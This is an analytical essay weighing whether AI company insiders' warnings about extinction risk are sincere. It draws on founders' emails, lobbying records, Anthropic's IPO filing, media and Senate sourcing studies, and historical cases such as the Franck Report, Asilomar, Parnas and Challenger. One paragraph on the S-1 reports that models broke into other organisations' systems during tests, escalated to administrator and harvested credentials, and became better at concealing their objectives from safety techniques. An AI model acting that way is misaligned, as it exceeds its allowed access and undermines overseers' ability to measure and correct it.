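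Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a business made many of the founders' private messages public. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not settle what the founders believed.

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The fuller text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that he also proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation" if it worked. The email combined concern about the technology with rivalry with Google and an attractive pay scheme.

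Another email suggests that the founders expected safety to limit what they could do. According to messages OpenAI published, Altman planned in November 2015 to have the bylaws require the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He also wanted researchers' employment contracts to mention the rule. He discussed these plans privately, so they probably weren't meant as publicity.

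Musk's fear seems to have been real too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him writing in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". But he was mostly afraid that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, would use AI to rule the world. That is a different danger from AI that nobody controls, and fear of a rival's AI is also a convenient reason to build one's own.

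The private journal of Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, fits self-interest better as a motive. In a 2017 entry, written when the founders were discussing a for-profit company, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* replies that Musk's lawyers picked out snippets, and that Musk had himself agreed to a for-profit structure. At worst, the entry shows that Brockman wanted to be rich, which doesn't mean he thought AI was safe.

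Private messages are better evidence of belief than press interviews, but they are also written for an audience. Altman was writing to a billionaire who already feared AI and whose money he wanted. Each side in the lawsuit also had reason to publicise the messages that helped its case. The emails are strong evidence that the founders didn't privately consider the danger a joke, but much weaker evidence of whether worry or ambition mattered more to them.

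### Lobbying on specific bills

A company that wants regulation to hurt its rivals should support strict rules that it can meet more easily than they can. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. In the same period OpenAI was lobbying European officials to weaken the AI Act, telling them that general-purpose systems like its own were not inherently high-risk. A year later it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

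OpenAI fought rules of the kind it had appeared to invite. This contradicts the simple version of the regulatory charge, and it is also a reason not to take the company's public requests at face value. A company may sincerely want regulation and still dislike a particular bill, but one that asks for rules in general and then opposes specific ones is behaving much as a self-interested firm would.

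Anthropic is a harder case. It asked for changes that softened SB 1047, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53. Early in 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, while Brockman helped fund a larger political fund that opposes strict state rules.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits sincerity fairly well. The law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they fall on Anthropic and not on start-ups. Rules designed to keep out newcomers would do the reverse. But Anthropic already published safety policies much like those the law requires, so compliance costs it less than it costs a large rival that had none. Its support for limits on chip exports to China also fits both sincerity and self-interest, because the policy would slow development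 that Anthropic considers dangerous and hold back its competitors.

Anthropic's proposals to slow AI development have so far committed it to little. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that the company suggested a slowdown days after it filed confidential papers to sell shares. The offer depended on other companies around the world agreeing and on some means of enforcement. A company would add those conditions whether it feared a race or wanted a reputation for caution without losing sales.

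### Anthropic's prospectus

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must describe the risks to investors in a registration document called an S-1. Investors can sue if the document misstates an important fact or is misleading because of an omission. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) had argued a month earlier that the filing would make candour expensive for the first time, because talk of extinction had until then helped the company stand out.

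The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing takes up 93 of 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that it contains 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length proves little, because companies commonly disclose a sprawling list of risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors who lose money sue over omitted risks and seldom over exaggerated ones, so lawyers have good reason to include everything.

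Legal liability is more useful for judging the specific facts in Anthropic's S-1. Mills reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one incident a model found a password, became an administrator, collected more credentials and read an individual's personal information. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". A company would be foolish to invent these disclosures when investors can sue over them, and they support some of its staff's earlier warnings.

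The passage on extinction is much more guarded. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders, then says that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Taken literally, the passage commits Anthropic only to the claim that some people are concerned, which Hubinger had already made obvious, and it gives no probability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk briefly, in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

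Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that harms appear in the filing only as possible costs to Anthropic. Such filings are written that way, so this is not a sign of indifference. But Anthropic also told investors in the filing that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings are free advertising.

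The marketing theory has some support. Ortutay (2026) observes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that AI's enormous risk and potential are together, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. In a letter to investors, Anthropic's founders said they had started the company largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers. When Coxon's resignation threatened the share sale, Anthropic promoted its safeguards as the strongest, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A moderate danger managed by a responsible company makes a more attractive pitch than Hubinger's blunter version, and Anthropic wrote its prospectus accordingly. The prospectus probably understates how worried Anthropic's staff are.

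Mowshowitz also finds that recursive self-improvement is central to Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Hubinger's fears centre on the same process. In his 2015 email, Altman gave the usual defence that someone will build the technology anyway and it had better be us. That argument could persuade either a truly frightened person or one who simply wants to own the winning company, so Anthropic's decision to carry on fits both explanations equally well.

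## Who reaches the press and government

Most people hear warnings about AI from journalists or politicians, who have to choose whom to listen to. Researchers have counted whom newspapers quote and whom legislators invite. In most of the press counts, people from companies are quoted more than outside academics, though often about products rather than danger.

### Whom newspapers quote

In 2018 researchers at Oxford University's Reuters Institute examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. They reported in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* that nearly 60 per cent of the articles focused on industry's products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the sources and universities 17 per cent. Later researchers used newer or larger samples, but they did not all count the same thing.

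| Newspapers and period | What researchers counted | Business | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six British outlets, 2018 | Sources | 33 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers, 2020 to 2022 | Interpretations of AI, by who offered them | 13 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Ten German newspapers and magazines, 2022 to 2024 | Quoted speakers | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |
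| The New York Times, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67 per cent | Less than 33 per cent |
| Eight Italian, Spanish, British and American newspapers, 2018 to 2024 | Articles naming at least one such organisation | 89 per cent | 50 per cent |

The last row has by far the largest sample, 37,954 articles, and comes from *Supplementary Materials for ‘Echoes of influence’* by García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026). They also found non-governmental organisations in 32 per cent of articles and trade unions in 4 per cent. But they counted the organisations named in each article, not the people quoted. A reporter writing about a new chatbot will name its maker even if they spoke only to a professor.

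A group's measured share of press coverage can depend heavily on how researchers count it. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, had coders record who offered each interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles. Reporters offered 63 per cent of the interpretations and politicians 3 per cent. When software instead counted the people and organisations that appeared as the subjects of sentences, politicians' share rose to 33 per cent, and scientists came out slightly ahead of business.

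The German figures are the best evidence that industry does not dominate the news. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues identified 1,247 speakers who commented on the technology behind chatbots, and found almost equal numbers from companies and from science. But among the 730 speakers they sorted by expertise, journalists quoted about twice as many who knew how to develop AI (41 per cent) as who had scientific knowledge of how it works (20 per cent). Another 25 per cent discussed its ethics. Lüders and colleagues call these categories tentative because their coders did not always agree.

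American reporters may lean further towards industry. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67 per cent of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles worked in commercial technology. Reporters described company staff as "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". This wording suggests that some journalists treat working at a company as the normal way to be an expert, though the study did not count how often it occurred, and the sample covered only three months of one newspaper.

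### Professors with company ties

Some academics reach the press partly because they also work for companies. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. Sixteen per cent of the academics had ties to industry, and they received 65 per cent of the mentions, about nine times as many per head as the others. Those with industry ties accounted for only 18 per cent of academic citations, so the quality or influence of their research does not easily explain the gap.

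Ties to companies may help academics get press coverage, because companies have large press offices. One British technology journalist reported getting at least one email about AI a day. Coverage may also lead to company ties, because companies try to hire academics who are already well known. Reporters under pressure also go back to people who have given them good quotes before, and some reuse quotes from other newspapers. More than half of the academics on the list had no mentions at all, while 12 people received 64 per cent of all mentions. Two of those 12 were philosophers, so some people who do no technical work still get into the news.

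### Coverage of companies is not coverage of warnings

Before ChatGPT, businesspeople in the news usually praised AI. Zai and colleagues found that business and political speakers were the most euphoric about it, while civil society groups, experts from outside science and ordinary citizens were more likely to describe it as a catastrophe than a salvation. Insiders' advantage in getting quoted therefore did not mean that their warnings were getting through.

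Readers can also encounter talk of extinction without any insider giving a warning. In *Media representation of AI in Italy*, Carrer and Chiusi (2026) studied 563 articles that four Italian newspapers printed between May and August 2024. The newspapers tended to describe AI's benefits as real and current, often relying on claims by the companies selling it, and its risks as future or philosophical, such as machines dominating humanity. The coverage left out civil society critics with more radical views and people whom AI had already harmed.

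Journalists do not necessarily favour those they mention most. García-García and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of each mention. In all eight newspapers, the tone was slightly more favourable towards academic institutions than towards business. In The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Guardian, the average mention of business was slightly negative. Companies are much more visible than universities in these newspapers, but the coverage gives readers no reason to conclude that companies are more trustworthy.

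### Whom senators invited

Congress first turned to a chief executive to learn about AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* reports that Altman testified on 16 May 2023, and that eight more hearings and three Senate briefings followed within months. Altman had also met lawmakers at a private dinner. In the AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, the institute's managing director, Sarah West, attributes the hearing's friendly tone to such events. She argues that executives encourage the belief that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand because that belief leaves decisions to the industry.

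Academics as well as company executives have warned the Senate about AI risk. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists the witnesses at six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Five people from companies and four professors testified at the first three. In July 2023, senators heard similar warnings at the same hearing from two outside academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and one executive, Dario Amodei.

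The last hearing in the series, in September 2024, was titled "Insiders' Perspectives". Its witnesses included William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in 2021. The series had no such hearing for philosophers. Senators evidently thought that having worked at an AI company was a reason to listen to someone, even if the company had rejected that person's complaint.

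Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, also held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) lists Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai among the guests at the first, along with union and civil society leaders. Only Schumer and three colleagues could question them. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks for the Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer told the guests that Congress needed developers, sceptics from outside the industry, and sceptics inside it with "the necessary technical experience". His examples of outsiders were labour and civil rights groups, and he mentioned technical experience only for insiders.

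Miller (2023) reports in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* that 13 of the 127 people who attended the first seven forums came from unions. The eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", was more balanced than the first. Of its 17 guests, 7 came from companies or investment firms, 5 from universities, and 5 from unions, think tanks and non-profits. One guest was Malo Bourgon, who ran the institute that Yudkowsky had founded.

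Schumer opened that meeting by giving each guest up to 30 seconds to state a p(doom). Bourgon's was in double figures. Russell told Miller that several people answered zero, and that this "coincided almost perfectly" with having a financial interest in AI. If he remembered correctly, most of the industry's representatives used their access to reassure senators. His account is hard to check because the meeting was private, and he was already campaigning for a pause.

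The forums led to a roadmap of recommendations rather than a law. The Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer and his three co-hosts, published it in May 2024, drawing on more than 150 participants. It recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence and left most questions about regulation to committees. The people who had warned of extinction took part in the forums but did not get the restrictions many of them wanted.

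A witness list can also reflect what a politician already thinks. In March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) reports that the industry witnesses talked about filling labour shortages and saving lives. Chairs will invite people like these if they want to promote AI, or Bengio if they fear it. The policy will then match the testimony even if no witness changes anyone's mind, so counting witnesses cannot show that an insider's status caused a policy.

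For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how industry might influence AI policy against the public interest. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, and seven mentioned status, meaning that officials may defer to people they admire. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a separate study that identified 27 patterns of corporate influence in news reports on international AI events. Both studies describe how influence could work, but neither measures how often it changes officials' decisions.

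### Donors and the AI safety network

Outsiders can also gain access through organisations that share their views. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities of the community behind many warnings about AI: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities spread a common set of values and methods, which members then carry into companies, universities and policy organisations.

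Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, joins a discussion group and takes a job building language models. Coxon followed a similar path. Such shared reading makes insiders and outside academics less independent of one another, but it does not make their argument wrong, any more than sharing textbooks and conferences makes climate scientists wrong.

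Money helped the network grow. Ahmed and colleagues point to the Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed many of the network's projects in 2022, before his company collapsed. In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was the main supporter of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on technology in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics complained that the fellows drew lawmakers' attention to extinction and away from present harms, and that Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon replied that it did not direct the fellows' work.

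Unlike most professors, these fellows worked in legislators' offices, which gave them access to decisions but not to unreleased models. A well-funded outsider can therefore have more contact with Congress than an engineer at OpenAI, which weakens the contrast between powerful insiders and ignored outsiders. It is harder to establish whether the fellows changed any policy, because the offices that wanted them were probably already interested in AI. A fair test would compare offices that got a fellow with offices that asked for one but did not get one.

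### From the extinction statement to Bletchley Park

Judging by the order of events, the one-sentence statement on extinction played a smaller part in Britain's 2023 response than is often claimed.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The British government announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
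| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute and quotes the statement |
| 1 and 2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park |

The taskforce and the meeting with executives both came before the statement, so the statement cannot have started the government's interest. It may well have helped bring about the summit, which Sunak announced eight days later. In October, he used the statement to explain why the risk deserved attention. He also had other reasons to act, including wanting to make Britain a centre for the AI industry.

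The summit's guest list included about 40 companies and a slightly larger number of academic and civil society organisations. More than 100 groups and individuals nevertheless complained in an open letter that the event gave too much influence to big technology companies and too little to workers and communities. Both can be true, because organisations can be invited without having a say in the agenda.

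At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models, but the institute started without legal power to demand access. Many people remember the summit for its billionaires, but it also gave an outside academic, Bengio, a lasting official role leading the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

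The earlier letter calling for a six-month pause had nearly 34,000 signatures by December 2023, with Bengio and Russell among the most prominent signatories, but no government ordered a pause. The heads of the three leading companies backed the extinction statement, and a summit followed. Their support may have made the difference, but a pause would also have been expensive, while the statement called for no particular action, so governments could respond to it by holding a meeting.

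### The response in autumn 2026

Politicians reacted to Coxon's resignation within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on his proposed ban on superintelligence. Lichtenberg adds that in Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. A week later, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and testing, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

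Cruz's remark was the most surprising, because he had long opposed strict rules for AI and chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, whose subcommittee had held the "Less Hype, More Help" hearing six months earlier. Sanders was already a critic of the industry, so his support is weaker evidence that Coxon was persuasive. But Cruz agreed only that the risk was frightening, which does not commit him to voting for anything.

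Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in backing Amodei's September call for a slowdown. In November Amodei, who still opposed a general pause, turned the call into a more detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposal would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

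David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Fair or not, the charge shows that an executive's support can be a political liability, because the same charge would make little sense against Russell or Sanders, who have no AI companies to protect.

Trump's position on AI risk shifted back and forth. On 14 September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax’* (2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed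 careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The task force came soon after the warnings, so they could have contributed to it. The polls, in which most of Trump's own voters saw at least a moderate risk, could also have contributed, as could the news that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. An intelligence chief is also a natural choice for a president whose main concern is China. Trump could have thought a task force was good politics without believing Coxon, Amodei or Bengio.

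By 5 December 2026 the task force was the main new federal body these events had produced, and it placed no limits on AI companies by itself. Congress had not enacted Sanders's ban or any of the requirements in Amodei's plan. Politicians in both parties had publicly supported Coxon's warning within days, but three months later no federal law restricted the training he had warned about.

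## Past alarms raised by practitioners

In 1945, physicists who had helped create the atomic bomb could not get their objections to the president. In 1974, biologists paused part of their own field worldwide with a single letter. Both groups were practitioners, people who work on the technology they warn about, so expertise alone can't explain why only the biologists succeeded. Four later cases help show what else affects whether practitioners' warnings succeed.

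### The atomic scientists

James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired a committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off a nuclear arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed first demonstrating the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

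The Franck Report of June 1945 estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Spies inside the American project had helped it, so the forecast was right partly for a reason the report did not give. The report was less accurate about the bomb's power. It expected that a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years, but the first test, five weeks later, was about that powerful. Security rules kept the Chicago scientists who wrote the report from much of what the bomb's designers at Los Alamos knew, so even these insiders saw only part of the project.

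Other insiders gave the government the opposite advice within days. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, wrote for a panel that included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also admitted, much as Franck's committee had, that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised. A leader who deferred to the people with the most access would have sided with the panel.

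Most of the Chicago scientists wanted Japan to have some warning. Daniels (1945) reported in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that 15 per cent chose the most effective military use. *Unexpected Opposition*, a short history of the dispute, adds that 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. It also says that somebody then presented the poll as 87 per cent in favour of military use. That total seems to include the 26 per cent who wanted a demonstration in the United States first.

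In July the physicist Leo Szilard appealed directly to President Truman in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asking him not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused detailed, published surrender terms. Szilard and 69 others signed it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back until August, and Truman never saw it. According to the museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town. Nobody knows whether Stimson ever read the report, and ten days before Franck's committee finished it, his advisers had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Both warnings probably failed at the first step of uptake, because the people who could act on them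 did not notice them.

The signatories also took a risk. Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard by 4 July, as his letter in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* shows. Officials later listed the signatories as "Important" or "Not Important", and Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks the officials used these lists to retaliate. Few signatories continued in weapons work after the war, though some no longer wanted to.

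Szilard had been far more successful in 1939, when he wrote the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the United States to begin work on a bomb. He had the same expertise in 1945, but he was then asking the government not to use the weapon he had offered it in 1939.

The arms race he and Franck feared did happen, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have prevented it, since Stalin already had a bomb programme. The practitioners were right about the danger, but that doesn't show their remedy would have worked.

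### A pause in genetic engineering

The biologists who raised an alarm in the 1970s could stop the work themselves. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found a simple way to make recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different species) and copy it in bacteria.

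In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in the journal Science. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had led the invention of the technique. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked other researchers to pause experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. They did not claim to know that these experiments were dangerous, but they knew that nobody had checked and that an escaped organism might multiply.

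Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. The signatories risked some annoyance from colleagues and a few months' delay, but not their jobs. They also kept the chance to profit, since Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique that November.

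About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records that they agreed most of the work could resume behind suitable barriers. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into binding rules for its grant holders in 1976.

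The danger proved smaller than the signatories had feared. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages, and the feared harm did not follow. This makes the case unusually easy to judge, because each relaxation tested whether the precaution had been necessary. According to the magazine Distillations, Berg told a television interviewer in 1977, before most of this evidence was available, that the pause had been right at the time but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

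The 1974 letter asked only for a short pause while researchers assessed a possible danger. Such a pause can be a good decision even if the danger turns out to be small, which is a reason not to dismiss the letter as a false alarm.

### A resignation over Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon responded with the Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed Star Wars, which studied ways to shoot missiles down from space and from the ground. David Parnas, a software engineer, joined the programme's advisory panel on computing in 1985 and resigned within weeks. *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that no other scientist hired by the programme was known to have quit.

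In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explains why he did not think anyone could trust the software for such systems. In most engineering, a small change in input causes a small change in output, so engineers can test some conditions and infer the rest. In software, one altered digit can send a program down a different path, and a large program has too many possible states to test them all. Programmers make a large program reliable by putting it to use and correcting the faults they find.

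A missile defence could not go through that process. It would face targets and decoys whose features the enemy had chosen, while relying on a network under enemy attack. Nobody could test it realistically beforehand, and programmers would have no time to fix it during a war that might last about an hour.

This argument contained no secrets, and any competent programmer could have made it. But Parnas himself was hard to dismiss. He had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft and had not previously objected to defence research, so nobody could easily call him a pacifist. He also gave up the panel's pay of $1,000 a day (Parnas 1988, *SDI*), though he kept his university post, a much smaller sacrifice than Kokotajlo was prepared to make at OpenAI.

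Parnas's former colleagues disagreed with him less than one might expect. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that suitable software was feasible, but only if engineers designed the whole defence around it. It called for loosely connected parts, so that tests of a few would show how the full system would perform. It also called battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem". Three years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, came closer to Parnas's view. It saw a significant probability of catastrophic failure, meaning the loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance, the first time it was used in a real war. Officials replied that the military had put other systems into service without testing them completely. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also rejected the finding.

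Computing experts had raised similar objections to missile defence in the late 1960s. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology policy, found that their opponents easily dismissed them as pessimists (summarised in Kanakia, *Who Speaks for Science?*). By the 1980s computing had gained standing as a science, the Defense Department was appointing its experts to more panels, and Parnas's resignation reached the front page of the New York Times. In *The problem of missile defence*, a review of Slayton's book, Webber (2014) says that the software argument began to register with the Reagan administration only after that.

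Slayton uses the term "disciplinary repertoire" for the rules, knowledge and habits that experts use to separate the technical part of a dispute from the political part. Physicists could point to laws of nature. *Speaking as scientists* finds that they reached some agreement on Star Wars, while computing experts remained divided between theory and practice. *Disciplining Technopolitics* finds that computing experts instead persuaded people by appealing to common sense, since everybody knew that computers crash.

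AI safety is now in much the same position as computing was then. It is a young field with no scientific laws for calculating whether a model will escape control. If Slayton is right, the field's standing limits how much authority any insider can have, and working at Anthropic cannot fully make up for that.

The United States never built the shield Reagan described. The end of the Cold War and the enormous cost explain this at least as well as Parnas's warning does. Nobody found out whether the software would have failed. His side of the argument lasted, and Cimbala (2014) observes in *Review Essay (No. 21)* that software engineers later became as important as nuclear physicists in judging missile defences. But in January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, now called Golden Dome (CSIS, *Golden Dome One Year In*, 2026). In Scientific American's *What’s the Plan for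 ‘Golden Dome’?*, a critic complains that the Pentagon has gutted the office that would have overseen its testing.

### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, asked NASA to postpone the launch of Challenger until the weather was warmer.

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between a booster's segments. Pressure at ignition made the joint flex, and the rings had to move within a fraction of a second to close the gap. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using cold rings to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring sealed late, hot gas could damage it, and by then the second might no longer work as a backup.

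The coldest previous launch had taken place a year earlier, with the rings at 53°F (12°C). Afterwards Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that gas had blown past the first one. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F, and their vice president, Robert Lund, presented this to NASA by telephone.

NASA's managers pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to separate good flights from bad ones. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had looked much worse, but he had no data to quantify the risk. The flights with no damage offered a better answer. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later counted damage on only 4 of 21 launches at 61°F or above, and on all three colder ones. If temperature made no difference,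 the chance that all three cold launches would be among the seven damaged ones was about 2 per cent.

NASA's George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol had a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers and told NASA to go ahead.

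Lund explained to the Presidential Commission how this happened. Before earlier flights, Thiokol always had to show that its rockets were ready. That evening its staff found themselves trying to prove that the rockets would fail, and they couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that they could not have correctly proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held on the launch that followed. Lund said he noticed only days later that the roles had switched.

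Requiring proof that a launch will fail makes no sense when a disaster is so much worse than a delay. If losing a shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as postponing a launch, waiting is the better choice when the cold adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Boisjoly's evidence easily met that standard, though it was far from proof.

According to Teitel, writing for History.com, the launch pad was at 36°F that morning, warmer than forecast but still far below the engineers' limit. A booster joint failed, and the seven people on board died. The engineers had been right about the danger and its cause.

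NASA's most senior launch officials did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Repeated success had also made the known O-ring fault seem normal. In 1985 NASA made the fault a formal reason not to launch, but its booster manager then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

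### The year-2000 computer fault

Many old programs stored years as two digits, so in January 2000 they might treat "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, debts or expiry dates. Bob Bemer, a former IBM programmer, warned about this in print in 1971, but few people responded. A 1993 article by the consultant Peter de Jager, "Doomsday 2000", drew far more attention. By the late 1990s governments and companies were correcting their software, at a worldwide cost usually estimated in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

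Many of the people who warned about the Y2K bug profited from doing so, including the consultants who sold the repairs, so a suspicious listener might have ignored them. But managers could check the warning themselves by setting a test computer's clock forward to 2000 and seeing what broke. An easy test like this can make a warning more believable than any sacrifice by the speaker could.

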